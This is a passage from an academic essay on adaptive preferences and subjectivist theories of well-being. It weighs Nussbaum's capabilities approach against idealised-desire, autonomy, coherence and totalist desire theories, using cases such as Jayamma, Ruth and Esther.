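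But this makes it harder to use cases of adaptation as evidence against subjectivism. If we need a theory of central goods to recognise which adaptations are bad, those adaptations can't be our main reason for believing the theory. Nussbaum doesn't need them to be, since she argues for her list of central goods separately, from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She also agrees with Sen that if a person can't get the nourishment she needs, this matters in itself, whether or not it makes her dissatisfied. That may be right, but subjectivists deny it when it is taken as a claim about benefit.

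A subjectivist can also try to explain the difference between opera and health without a list, by looking at the person's other wants. Giving up on opera frustrates few of them, while bad health frustrates nearly all. This explanation works well for clean water and for Jayamma's pay, since she could have spent higher wages on things she did want for her children. It works less well for being treated as an equal.

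### How much desire still counts

Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. One is subjective welfarism, which treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes and bases social choice on adding them up in some way. She objects that a government following this view would have to leave the kiln's wages alone because Jayamma accepts them. The other, which she calls platonism, is the view that people's desires play no part in justifying the claim that something is good. On that view, the fact that the women of Andhra Pradesh are glad of the changes in their lives and wouldn't go back would add nothing to the argument for clean water.

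Nussbaum's middle position starts from a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily integrity, political liberties and literacy. She argues for the list separately, and she counts a habitual preference for something on it but not an equally strong habitual preference against it. Desires therefore have some influence on the theory, but a central good stays on the list even if someone doesn't want it.

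Desires help to identify what belongs on the list. Nussbaum used to think of property as merely a means to other things and gave it little prominence. Then she met women in India who cared intensely about holding land in their own names, and she decided that her thinking had been muddled. Her revised list gives property rights a much larger place.

Desires also help to justify Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. A political system is more likely to last if people want what it secures for them. Nussbaum also thinks that respecting people means giving their desires some political weight, because desires are an intelligent part of who they are. She relies mainly on desires that people form with adequate information and without intimidation. She denies that anyone can specify such conditions without assuming substantive values, and this is her main complaint against theories that define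 a person's good by informed desire. If the vast majority of people had not wanted the central capabilities over a long period, there might still be arguments that the capabilities were good for them, but "one very important political reason would be lost".

Nussbaum borrows a test from Elster to show that people do want the capabilities on her list. If people's preferences change because they have learned something, the change is unlikely to reverse. Women who learn to read don't wish to become illiterate again, and women who have gained political liberties don't want to give them up. Nussbaum says that none of her stories could plausibly run in reverse. Some women do return to the veil, or to life at home after working outside it, but she replies that they rarely ask the state to take the choice away from everybody. Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman, regretted giving up the veil but still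 vehemently opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. The test can also count against items on the list. People who get used to having access to nature can apparently get used to doing without it, so Nussbaum is less confident that it belongs there.

Nussbaum herself raises the obvious objection that if desires are so easy to shape, any regime can justify itself by pointing to desires it has produced. She answers that human personality has a structure that culture does not wholly create, so culture can blunt the desires for food, health and security but cannot remove them altogether. She quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument could convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry.

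This answer creates a difficulty for the argument against subjectivism. If malnourished women who do not complain still desire health, then their deprivation frustrates that desire, and a subjectivist can say that it is bad for them for that reason. The more robust Nussbaum makes these desires, the less her cases show that something can benefit a person who has no favourable attitude toward it. She would still have a case against policies that rely on what people ask for, which is her main concern in the chapter. But a critic of subjectivism needs examples of people who have actually lost the desire.

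### The charge of paternalism

Opponents of feminist campaigns ask what right outsiders have to tell women what is good for them, and whether consciousness-raising isn't just another kind of brainwashing. Nussbaum denies that it is insulting or colonial to say that oppression has shaped what people want. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, used the same idea against British rule. Writing in prison, he compared India to a country house in which the Indians had come to accept their place in the servants' quarters and to hope at best for individual promotion upstairs.

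Nussbaum's main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. She sees no conflict between this freedom and her refusal to let all existing desires shape the list of capabilities, because the list covers which opportunities a constitution should guarantee, not what citizens may do with them. She compares this to religious liberty, where a state can require everyone to respect other people's freedom of conscience, whatever they would prefer, without imposing a religion on anybody. If the guarantee depended on everyone's current desires, it would protect people's choices less securely.

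However, a government that aims at capabilities can meet its goal while an adapted person's life stays much the same. Robeyns points out in her LibreTexts chapter that someone may have a capability and still believe it is unavailable to her or that she ought not to use it. If Ruth stays at home because she learned long ago that books were not for her, an official who looks only at capabilities will attribute her absence to free choice.

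Nussbaum expects this to happen less often over time, because education, equal respect and safety from violence also change the conditions in which people form their desires. A girl who grows up in Ruth's town after the class opens may never come to believe that reading is not for her. Ruth herself may need more than access to the class, such as the company of other women who learned late. SEWA did something similar in Gujarat, where poor women watched videos of health workers who were women like themselves, and came away confident that they could learn to do the same.

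## The reply that only corrected attitudes count

Many subjectivists agree with Nussbaum that Jayamma's acceptance of her wages is a poor guide to what is good for her, but they deny that explaining why requires a list of central goods. They say that Jayamma was badly placed to judge, and that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were better placed. Counting the attitudes a person would have under better conditions, instead of her actual ones, is called idealisation.

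Philosophers had reasons to idealise that had nothing to do with deprivation. In Heathwood's example, someone craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The pie would be bad for him, and he probably wouldn't want it if he knew. Railton's thought also leaves room for correction, since it concerns what would attract a person "if he were rational and aware".

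The reply revises premise 1 of the argument from adaptive preferences. On this view, equal pay benefits Jayamma if she would favour it under the right conditions, so she may be missing a benefit even though she is now indifferent to it. The reply works only if the conditions are demanding enough to undo her adaptation. The theorist must also be able to state them without saying which things are good for people, because otherwise the theory relies on a list of goods.

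### Full information and careful reasoning

The least controversial correction is to supply missing facts. The economist Christopher Bliss, whom Nussbaum discusses, accepts that people in a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are, while an expert will know. He compares their mistake to imperfect vision. This correction covers the women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't know they were malnourished. It helps less with Jayamma, who knew what the kiln paid women. She may have been wrong to think it would never pay them more, but learning this would not necessarily make her mind the pay.

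John Harsanyi made a person's own wants the ultimate criterion of her good, but he distinguished the preferences her behaviour reveals from her "true preferences". These are the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Whether Jayamma's acceptance counts as a true preference depends on the last condition. It does not count if growing used to unequal treatment over a lifetime has put her in the wrong state of mind, but Harsanyi did not say whether it would.

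The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure in more detail in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person reflects repeatedly and clearly on the available information. Nobody uses evaluative language, applies the pressure of their prestige, offers rewards, threatens punishments or induces artificial feelings. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, or if the treatment would produce it. Brandt expected it to remove four kinds of mistake:

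- desires that depend on false beliefs
- generalisations from untypical examples
- attitudes that a culture passes on although experience of the thing itself would not have produced them
- exaggerated desires that come from deprivation early in life

Jayamma may have made a mistake of the third kind. If the people around her taught her that a woman should expect less for her work, and nothing in her own experience of the work supports this, the therapy should remove the attitude. But she might then have no reason to accept low pay and still not want anything better. The mistakes Brandt describes are mostly attitudes that the therapy would remove, but to help Jayamma it would have to produce a desire she lacks.

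In Railton's own version, what benefits a person is what an informed version of her would want for her as she actually is. The philosopher James Griffin had noticed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now, before he had trained his palate, would not benefit him. Heathwood explains that Railton's theory avoids this problem because the informed Griffin would be choosing for the untrained one. Likewise, an informed Jayamma advising the woman at the kiln would surely recommend the higher wage, because the actual Jayamma could spend it on her children. Whether she would also recommend equal treatment for its own sake depends on whether she cares about it, and information alone may not determine that.

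### Autonomy

L. W. Sumner starts from happiness instead of desire. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he holds that a person is well off when she is authentically happy with her life. To be authentically happy, she must be informed about her life and judge it by her own values, not values that result from social conditioning. The second requirement covers people who know all the facts but judge them by standards that others taught them.

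This fits Jayamma better than an information requirement does. Suppose she not only doesn't complain but says she is satisfied with her life. She is well informed about her wages, but the same arrangements that underpay her also shaped her view of what a woman may expect, so Sumner does not have to take her satisfaction at face value.

It is less clear what he can say would be good for her instead, since setting aside one attitude doesn't supply another. He could ask what would satisfy her if she had grown up without the conditioning, but everyone learns their values from someone, so he would have to say which upbringings condition people and which educate them. If the difference is that an education teaches people to value what is worth having, he needs a list of goods. One way to draw the line without such a list is Colburn's test of whether an influence could work only while hidden.

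Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, doubts that any requirement of this kind can work. People's values may need correcting as well as their factual beliefs, and it is hard to see how a theory can correct someone's values while leaving her with authority over her own good. Hawkins argues that Sumner's requirement fails because it concentrates on the social origins of values. A woman who grew up on a remote farm with no school in reach might be as indifferent to books as Ruth's neighbour Miriam, even if nobody ever told her that girls shouldn't read. Miriam's family and neighbours trained her to be indifferent, so Sumner can discount her contentment as conditioned. He seems to have no grounds for discounting the other woman's, although both are missing the same thing.

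Badhwar, in *Happiness*, reports Sumner's reasons for not adding a list of goods. If we require that a life be truly good for the person who lives it, our account of what is good for her is circular, and if we use standards of morality or excellence, we are no longer giving an account of what is good for her. Badhwar argues that both objections fail. The first looks weak against a list that names particular goods, since someone who says that health and knowledge benefit people may be wrong but hasn't argued in a circle.

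### Coherence

Dale Dorsey's theory, a form of judgement subjectivism, bases benefit on what a person judges to be good for her rather than on her desires or happiness. A recovering addict may desire a drug without valuing it, and Dorsey thinks it would be alienating to tell him that taking it is good for him.

Actual judgements can go wrong, so on Dorsey's view something is good for a person if and only if she would believe that it is good for her, were her beliefs about her own good coherent and had she fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, illustrates both conditions with a would-be philosopher. Suppose he believes that being a philosopher is good for him but doesn't believe this of any of the activities that being a philosopher consists in. If his beliefs became coherent, he would either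 come to value the activities or stop valuing the career. Or suppose he values the career only because he expects it to bring him fame and fortune. If he fully considered what the life is like, he would stop valuing it.

This theory can build on an attitude Jayamma already had, since she fiercely defended her bodily integrity. Suppose she thinks it is good for her that other people respect her body, and she can find no reason why respect should stop being good for her at work. Coherence might then lead her to value equal treatment at the kiln, but it might instead lead her to care less about her body. Like the would-be philosopher, she could restore coherence in two ways, because the theory requires only that she remove the conflict, whichever judgement she gives up.

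Dorsey also draws on what he calls "value data", which come from lives as people experience them. These data include more than a person's general opinions about what women should expect, but their effect depends on which lives they come from. If they come only from the life Jayamma has led, her exhaustion may count against her acceptance, but she has no experience of fair pay to compare with her own pay. If they also come from lives she could have led, they include the judgements of a Jayamma who earned a man's wage and would hate to lose it. But they still include the judgements of the contented Jayamma, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one set of judgements to the other.

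### Do the corrections assume what is good?

Nussbaum argues that idealisers reach acceptable verdicts only by slipping their own values into the procedure. Brandt is her main example, because he claimed that cognitive psychotherapy was "value-free". He thought it would remove people's aversion to collecting garbage and to marrying someone of another race, since these aversions come from culture rather than experience. Nussbaum agrees that a child without cultural training would probably have neither aversion. But such a child might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice, and Brandt didn't want to remove those.

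His other examples have similar problems. In one, a wealthy man who grew up fatherless in the Depression makes his family unhappy by buying second-hand clothes and eating stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt says the man's desire to save is exaggerated, but we can't judge that without some view about the value of money. Brandt also argued that suicide over a disappointment in love is irrational, because a vigorous plan of action would probably lead the person to someone he liked at least as well. Nussbaum replies, "Well, perhaps," but calls this a moral position "masquerading as value-free science".

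Nussbaum makes the same charge against Harsanyi. If the state of mind most conducive to rational choice excludes fear and traditional hierarchy and includes a sense of one's own worth, he can get the right answers about Vasanti and Jayamma, but he is then far from letting people's own wants decide. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that society should satisfy. That exclusion is weaker evidence for Nussbaum's charge, at least where benefit is concerned, because Harsanyi was saying which wants other people should help to satisfy, and a spiteful man may still benefit from getting what he wants.

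Nussbaum's third target is the economist Gary Becker. In his 1992 Nobel address, Becker observed that women and minorities often invest too little in their own education because they grew up believing they can't do what other people can. She thinks he relies on an unstated theory of justice and capability when he treats these choices as bad for the people who make them.

Becker's case is the easiest for a subjectivist to answer, and Nussbaum gives most of the answer in a footnote. She suggests that a woman who turns down an education may still want a flourishing life but may have false beliefs about how to get one. If we correct those beliefs, her own wants give her a reason to study, and we don't have to assume that education is good in itself.

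More generally, an idealiser can ask what a woman would want if nobody were intimidating her, because intimidation makes it hard to find out what she wants. Nussbaum herself notes that women often say one thing in front of people who oppress them and another to people they trust. An audiologist likewise needs a quiet room to test someone's hearing, but doesn't assume that quiet makes life better. Brandt was wrong to call the absence of intimidation value-free, but it can be a condition for finding out about a person's good without being part of that good.

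This answer doesn't extend to a sense of one's own worth. Getting a frightening husband out of the room may let Vasanti say what she already wants, but giving Jayamma more self-respect may change what she wants, and anyone who requires it has chosen the direction of the change. Nussbaum makes this point with SEWA's videos, which gave poor women confidence as well as information. We regard that as an improvement, but we wouldn't say the same of videos that taught women to hide in the house all day or to believe that they were made for abuse. The difference needn't be that SEWA's videos showed the truth and the others wouldn't, as an idealiser might reply. A film about contented women who never go out could be accurate in every detail, and the claim that women were made for abuse is wrong mainly as a claim about value, which is the kind of belief that Brandt's therapy doesn't address.

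An idealiser's best option is to give up these extra conditions. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes a simpler version proposed by Richard Arneson. It counts the preferences a person would have on her own behalf if she deliberated calmly and clearly for as long as she needed, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Arneson compared the good, on this view, to "an empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. Nussbaum's charge has little force against this version, because its conditions don't require anyone to want education or equality. For the same reason, we can't be sure that an adapted person who met the conditions would want either.

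The reply could add a condition about why a preference changed. Voorhoeve suggests that if the change came from coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment, this might discredit the person's new view of her own welfare. This seems right, but every environment limits people somehow, so we need some view about which opportunities matter to judge which limits are undue. We need such a view to say, for example, that a town without a school limits girls unduly while a town without an opera house does not.

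### When information changes nothing

Suppose we give Ruth all the information there is. She learns what novels are like, how it feels to read a letter from her sister, and what reading has meant to women who learned late. She considers all this calmly and still doesn't want to learn to read. Heathwood discusses the man who counts blades of grass, and doubts that learning everything about the alternatives would always rid someone of such a desire. He mentions a suspicion that people who think it would are unconsciously assuming that idealisation removes desires for things that aren't good to get. We have no better reason to think that information must create a desire in Ruth.

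Subjectivists can reply that it usually would, as it apparently did in Andhra Pradesh. Nussbaum herself argues that the desire for central capabilities comes from learning, so a theory that counts informed desires will agree with her about most actual people. (The government programme in Andhra Pradesh was not value-free, as she says herself, so it shows what consciousness-raising can do and not what information can do by itself.)

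This reply still does not cover people whose preferences have adapted most deeply. The theory implies that Ruth is missing something if learning what books contain would revive her old curiosity, but that she is missing nothing if her upbringing destroyed it beyond revival. It therefore implies that the more completely her family suppressed her curiosity, the less they harmed her as an adult.

Dorsey's theory faces a related difficulty. Kelley imagines Felicity, a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She has a happy marriage, children who love her, friends, a successful career and great skill at the piano. Her beliefs about her own good are coherent, since she thinks nothing is good for her, and we can suppose she has considered every alternative. So the theory implies that none of the good things in her life benefit her. It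 would also imply that nothing harms Mallory, a prisoner who shares Felicity's opinion and whose captors torture her every day.

Someone could reach a similar position through upbringing instead of philosophy. Sen was answering writers who said that a typical woman in rural India might find a question about her own welfare unintelligible. If a woman has no beliefs about what is good for her, as distinct from what is good for her family, she has no such beliefs to make coherent. Dorsey has a better answer here than he has about Felicity, because a woman who has never considered the question might form these beliefs once she did, while Felicity has considered it and made up her mind. But his answer depends on what the woman would come to think, and a lifetime of putting her family first might determine that.

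A subjectivist can also accept the result for the few people whom no information would move. We find it hard to believe that reading would do nothing for Ruth, perhaps because we imagine an ordinary woman who would enjoy it once she could read. But this Ruth knows exactly what reading is like, is making no mistake, and isn't attracted to any of it. Railton thought that a good that didn't appeal to someone even under these conditions would be alien to her, which is fairly persuasive in Ruth's case. It would be less persuasive if she were sick or hungry instead of illiterate.

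### Can the corrected person speak for the actual one?

A fully informed Jayamma who had reasoned without error about every life open to her would be a very unusual person, and it isn't obvious why her opinions should decide what is good for the actual Jayamma, who works at a brick kiln. Heathwood thinks Griffin's caviar example reveals this problem. People become subjectivists because they think a person's good has to appeal to her, but counting only corrected attitudes makes her good depend on what would appeal to somebody else.

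Railton's ideal adviser at least considers the actual person, but may not be kind to him. An informed Griffin might find his old ignorance pathetic and wish himself ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person he advises. But then, as Heathwood points out, we would be defining what is good for someone as what an adviser who wanted what is good for him would want him to get, which looks circular.

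Dorsey replies that idealisation can play different roles in a subjectivist theory, and that both critics and defenders have overlooked this. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes. According to Kelley, the usual way to do this is to replace a person's actual values with the ones she would have if she were better informed or more rational. Dorsey instead uses the ideal conditions to determine what she already values. On this view, the man who expects philosophy to make him famous doesn't really value philosophy, and telling him so doesn't substitute someone else's values for his own.

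The reply is a good answer where the correction is small. Vasanti hated the violence all along, so a Vasanti who thought clearly about her marriage and wanted to leave it would be recognisably the same woman. The reply is harder to apply where somebody would have to give up most of what she believes about women, marriage and work. Nussbaum ends her chapter with Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti", in which a young man loves his educated wife and watches his family's cruelty ruin her health. He could take her away, but his father forbids it, and she dies. At first he contrasts his true feelings with what custom demands, but then he recognises that the custom is in his blood too. Nussbaum concludes that in their relations with some others, people may just be their habits, with "no autonomous person beneath the weight of those habits". She is writing about how men treat women, and she thinks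 what people want for themselves has a firmer structure. But if a woman's low expectations run as deep as this man's obedience, a procedure that removes them may not reveal what she already valued.

An idealiser could allow only corrections that the actual person would accept as improvements. This would keep the corrected person close to her, and it would work for someone like Vasanti, who was glad of what she learned. But a woman who believes that it isn't her place to question her husband may not accept the correction she most needs. So this limit leaves in place some of the adaptations that idealisation was supposed to undo, and without it the corrected person may again be a stranger to the actual one. The philosopher Stéphane Lemaire rejects idealisation altogether.

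A purely procedural condition can therefore give Nussbaum's verdict about many deprived people, probably most, but it can't guarantee that verdict because its result isn't fixed in advance. She wants literacy and bodily integrity to stay on the list even for a woman if no amount of reflection would lead her to care about them. Nussbaum's own check on her list isn't neutral either. She favours desires that people form with information and without intimidation, and she acknowledges that these conditions overlap with the capabilities on the list, so it is no surprise that the results tend to agree.

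A neutral procedure would not satisfy Nussbaum even if its results always matched her views. She thinks deprivation matters in itself, so she doubts that relieving it should be justified by what a procedure makes people want. An idealiser and Nussbaum could therefore agree about everything Jayamma lacks and still disagree about why lacking it makes her worse off.

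## The reply that attitudes count as they are

A subjectivist who worries that the corrected Jayamma would be too different from the actual one can instead count her attitudes as they are, including her acceptance of low pay. But the argument from adaptive preferences then seems to apply again, because a woman who has what she wants appears to lack nothing. Some subjectivists answer that adapting is often sensible. Others answer that a person can have everything she wants and still miss out on a great deal, and that subjectivism can explain why.

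### Uninformed enthusiasm

In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016), Lemaire imagines a young man who badly wants to be a philosopher but has little idea what the work is like. If he understood it, he would rather be a political activist. For now he can't take the information in, and he gets annoyed with anyone who offers it. The philosopher David Sobel's theory implies that activism would be good for him, although it doesn't appeal to him. Dorsey's theory implies that neither career would be, since he doesn't want to be an activist now and wouldn't want to be a philosopher if he understood the work. Lemaire thinks philosophy is good for him now. He argues that otherwise we can't easily explain why it would be wrong to disregard the young man's enthusiasm.

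Railton's thought rules out benefits that don't matter to the person. Lemaire adds that whatever does matter to a person is good for them, at least to some extent. His argument for this addition is weak, because we could respect the young man's enthusiasm without thinking that its object is good for him. Lemaire doubts that respect could require this, but we respect a man's wish to give his savings to charity whether or not the gift is good for him. Lemaire also says he is addressing people who are already subjectivists.

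His other argument is better. Much of the good of drinking wine is finding out what one likes, including that one no longer likes an old favourite. Part of the good of a new friendship is not yet knowing the other person. Someone who counted only the attitudes we would have with full information would leave these goods out. This shows that an uninformed attachment can be good for a person, though not that every such attachment is.

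### Giving up as good sense

Stoics and Epicureans began from the idea that happiness depends on getting what one wants, so it is unwise to want what one can't get. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which someone loses a desire because having that desire, in her situation, does not make her happy. The process can be as deliberate as a Stoic's training or almost unconscious, but most cases, such as telling oneself to get over a former lover, fall in between. It differs from sour grapes because the person doesn't conclude that the thing was never worth having. It also differs from resignation, in which she still wants the thing but has learned to treat her own wants as unimportant.

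Breakey thinks people are usually happier for adapting in this way. They avoid disappointment and the anxiety of wanting something that depends on luck. Some wants are unpleasant to have, and a hopeless one takes time and effort away from other wants. He also draws on the Stoic Epictetus, who held that anyone who can grant or refuse what you want is your master. Once Ruth stopped wanting to go to school, her family could no longer disappoint her by saying no.

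Donald Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, on which Breakey draws, offers a test for telling good adaptations from bad ones. An adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would really harm her. Most people care about their own happiness, so Breakey expects them to endorse most preferences they formed in order to be happy. He makes an exception for misinformed adaptation, as with the girls Epictetus described, who noticed that men valued them only for giving pleasure and so pinned their hopes on looking attractive. They may not have known that there were other ways to be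 happy, or how briefly this one would last.

Bruckner's test is easy to pass if people examine their preferences by the standards they already have. Jayamma would probably approve of not yearning for a man's wage, since yearning had never helped anyone at the kiln. If she must first acquire other standards, the test becomes another form of idealisation. Even the easy version corrects people a little, because it excludes any preferences they would disown, whereas Lemaire would count those preferences too.

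Ordinary opinion gives Bruckner some support. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay people's views about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often thought she had adapted, and tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. But an attitude can be rational in someone's position without the position being good for her. A climber who cuts off his trapped hand to save his life acts rationally but still loses the hand. Breakey and Bruckner answer the complaint that adapted people are irrational or lack autonomy, but the argument against subjectivism depends only on the claim that these people lack something that would benefit them.

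Breakey's defence also depends on circumstances that can change. Ruth had good reason to stop wanting to read while nobody would teach her, but that reason disappears when the council opens its evening class. She may still prefer her evenings at home, and Breakey would respect her refusal. But he denies that such a preference can justify decisions about other people's opportunities. A woman in a repressive society may reasonably decide that paid work is not for her. If she also concludes that it is wrong for all women, including her daughters, Breakey thinks she has moved from sensible adaptation to sour grapes.

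### Adding up satisfactions

In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Lemaire argues that replacing adapted attitudes with idealised ones is a mistake, and that ordinary subjectivism can explain why an adapted person's well-being should not be limited to getting what she has settled for. The main step comes from his 2016 article. If it is good for someone to get what she wants, it is surely better for her to get more of what she wants. So we can criticise a whole set of desires because another set might have brought her more satisfaction, even if we can't say that any desire in it is mistaken.

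The simplest theory of this kind is totalist. It adds up the strengths of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the strengths of her frustrated ones:

well-being = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Suppose that Ruth today has three small desires, each with a strength of 2. She wants a tidy house, a daily cup of tea with Miriam and quiet evenings, and she gets all three. Suppose also that as a girl she wanted equally modest things and got them, but she also wanted to go to school, with a strength of 5, and couldn't. If she learned to read, she would keep her three present desires and also want to read her sister's letters (5), read novels (6) and help her neighbours with official forms (4). She would manage all of these. She would also want to go to college (3), but wouldn't manage to.

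| Ruth's desires | Satisfied | Frustrated | Total | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a girl who wants to go to school | 6 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| Now, with no wish to read | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| If she learned to read | 21 | 3 | 18 | 88% |

Ruth now gets everything she wants, so relative to her desires she is as well off as she could be. She is also badly off compared with the life she could have, which scores three times as much even though it contains a disappointment. The totalist can agree with Breakey that she gained by giving up her wish to go to school, since her total rose from 1 to 6. But satisfying the wish would have raised it to 11. Anyone who says that subjectivism can find nothing wrong with Ruth's life is probably thinking of the last column.

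This reply accepts premise 1 of the argument from adaptive preferences but rejects step 3. Ruth doesn't yet want to read her sister's letters, but reading them would benefit her because she would want to read them if she could. The totalist asks what Ruth would want, and get, if she could read, whereas an idealiser asks what she would want after careful thought about books. If she would find reading as dull as she expects, the new desires never form and the class doesn't benefit her. So this theory doesn't guarantee that literacy benefits everyone either.

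The totalist can keep Railton's thought while telling Ruth, who feels no need for more desires, that she would be better off with them. The totalist counts things like letters and novels as the benefits in the bottom row, not the new desires themselves, and each of these things would appeal to Ruth by the time she had it. Only someone who thinks a benefit must attract her in advance has to reject the reply, and that requirement would mean very few people could benefit from discovering anything.

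Lemaire adds that changing one's desires usually involves some loss. Two years of evening classes would take away Ruth's quiet evenings and might embarrass her. These losses count on his theory, because what she wants now is good for her now. A reformer who thought her present satisfactions worthless might overlook them. A gain of 12 for the rest of her life would easily outweigh the losses if Ruth is forty, but might not if she is ninety. Lemaire leaves open the separate question of whether anyone may push her to change.

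### Is the total the right thing to count?

The sum requires numbers for the strength of desires, and these numbers must be comparable across lives. A ranking of options does not provide such numbers, which is the problem Elster's ordinal utilitarian faces. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2021), the philosopher Jacob Barrett repeats his earlier advice that subjectivists should base well-being on desires instead of preferences, because otherwise they could not compare one person's well-being with another's.

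Barrett replies to Van der Deijl and Brouwer, who accept this advice but object that no desire theory gives plausible results when people gain or lose desires. Both columns of the table have awkward consequences. If we go by the share of satisfied desires, a depressed man who has lost interest in everything except lying on the sofa is as well off as he could be. If we go by the total, a contented monk with few desires may be worse off than a rich man who keeps wanting and buying new things, which most people would hesitate to say.

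Barrett defends the total, and briefly suggests that it may also deal with adaptive desires. The monk seems to me a smaller problem for Barrett than he first appears, since a few strong desires can outweigh many weak ones, and the monk may care more about prayer than the rich man cares about cars. A totalist can also accept the Epicurean advice to drop wants that we can't satisfy, because each one reduces the total. He can't accept the further idea that a small set of satisfied desires is as good as a large one whatever their strength. That further idea is the one that would make Ruth's present life as good as any other.

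A theory that rewards people for having more satisfied desires also rewards them for acquiring desires just because they are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit described a drug that would make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful to take, and Parfit promises you a lifetime's supply. He thought it absurd that he would benefit you by getting you addicted, yet each morning's dose adds a large number to the total. (A machine that gave people strong desires and immediately satisfied them would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

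### Doing something and being drawn to it

Parfit's addict takes the drug every day, but it may not appeal to him. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, we want whatever we are disposed to try to get, so anything we do voluntarily is something we wanted to do. In the other sense, we want a thing only if it genuinely appeals to us. Heathwood borrows Justin Gosling's example of a man who longs for a walk in the country after a morning's work. The man gets a note from a badly depressed acquaintance and, with a sinking heart, goes to see him instead. He most wanted the visit in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, but only the walk appealed to him.

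Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. He would still count people's actual desires, without idealising them or requiring them to be autonomous. But he would not count a merely behavioural desire, however reliably the person acts on it. On this view, if the addict takes his drug without any enthusiasm, it does him no good. This fits Railton's thought, which was about what a person finds attractive, not what they are disposed to do.

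Heathwood developed the distinction to deal with addicts, people who sacrifice themselves for others and similar cases, but it is just as useful for resignation. Jayamma goes to the kiln every morning and would choose it over having no wages. An economist who inferred her desires from her choices might credit her with a strong desire that she satisfies every day. On Heathwood's theory, it adds nothing to her well-being unless something about the work appeals to her. Carrying bricks for less than a man earns may not appeal to her at all. (Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defends preference theories against such cases by denying that deprived women prefer their condition.)

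Resigned people can also be attracted to something and do nothing about it. Breakey's example of resignation is Vasanti, who stayed with her husband but never came to prefer the abuse. Her inaction hid a strong frustrated desire, which the totalist should subtract from her total. A resigned woman's total may therefore be much lower than her behaviour suggests, because she isn't attracted to what she has and is still attracted to what she has given up.

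This makes well-being harder to measure. Economists favour the behavioural sense partly because they can observe choices, and Heathwood accepts that attraction is harder to detect. Extreme resignation is also a problem for the theory. A woman so worn down that nothing attracts or repels her any more has no satisfied or frustrated desires, so her total is zero. The totalist can say that her life is far worse than it could be, but cannot say, as most people would, that it is going badly for her in itself.

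Resignation and adaptation are different, however. Ruth may really enjoy her tea with Miriam and her quiet evenings. Heathwood's distinction rules out many apparent counterexamples, but not those involving people who have come to love what was left to them.

### A full life of adapted desires

Ruth's present life scored badly because her desires were few and weak. Esther grew up in the same town and also learned that school was not for girls. She runs a large household. She wants it to run well, her sons to prosper, to keep the fasts and, most of all, to be an obedient wife. She is healthy and has no false beliefs about her situation. She looks forward to her days with enthusiasm, gets almost everything she wants, and would endorse all of it on reflection. Suppose her total is 60. If she had gone to school and found a job, she would have had other strong desires and some disappointments,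 and her total would have been 55.

Esther loses nothing overall on any of these replies. Her preferences pass Bruckner's test, she has adapted in Breakey's sense without being resigned, her life appeals to her as Heathwood requires, and the totalist's sum puts her 5 ahead. These subjectivists must therefore accept that she is better off than she would have been with an education and an income of her own, that her lack of both is no misfortune for her overall, and that somebody who gave her the other life would have made her worse off. Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about Parfit's addict. If the drug really appeals to him each morning and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks the addiction benefits him, much as being introduced to an enjoyable new hobby would, even if he wishes he didn't have it.

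Subjectivists need not approve of Esther's town. Lemaire points out that his theory leaves us free to judge what people want by other standards, including moral ones. A subjectivist can hold that keeping girls out of school is unjust even when a girl ends up happy, and so that the town wronged Esther without making her worse off. Breakey would add that Esther's contentment is no reason to keep her daughters at home.

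That isn't so hard to believe about the housekeeping and the fasts. Plenty of women who had other options have loved lives like that, and we don't usually feel sorry for them. It is much harder to believe about obedience. Esther's total would be the same even if most of it came from carrying out orders her husband gave only to be obeyed.

Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, considers a woman who comes to want, in Heathwood's stronger sense, to have very little food, money or education and few rights. His theory there, that people benefit from experiences in which they seem to be getting what they genuinely desire, appears to imply that she is doing very well. He avoids this conclusion by making the value of an enjoyment depend partly on the objective worth of what the person enjoys. If a woman had a great life despite her oppression, and now has the same amount of enjoyment but gets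 some of it from the oppression itself, she is worse off than before. If she was simply miserable and now enjoys her condition, she is somewhat better off. Both verdicts seem right, and such a discount could bring Esther's 60 below 55. But a subjectivist can't apply it, because it depends on a judgement about the worth of obedience that Esther doesn't share.

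## The reply that the origin of a preference is irrelevant

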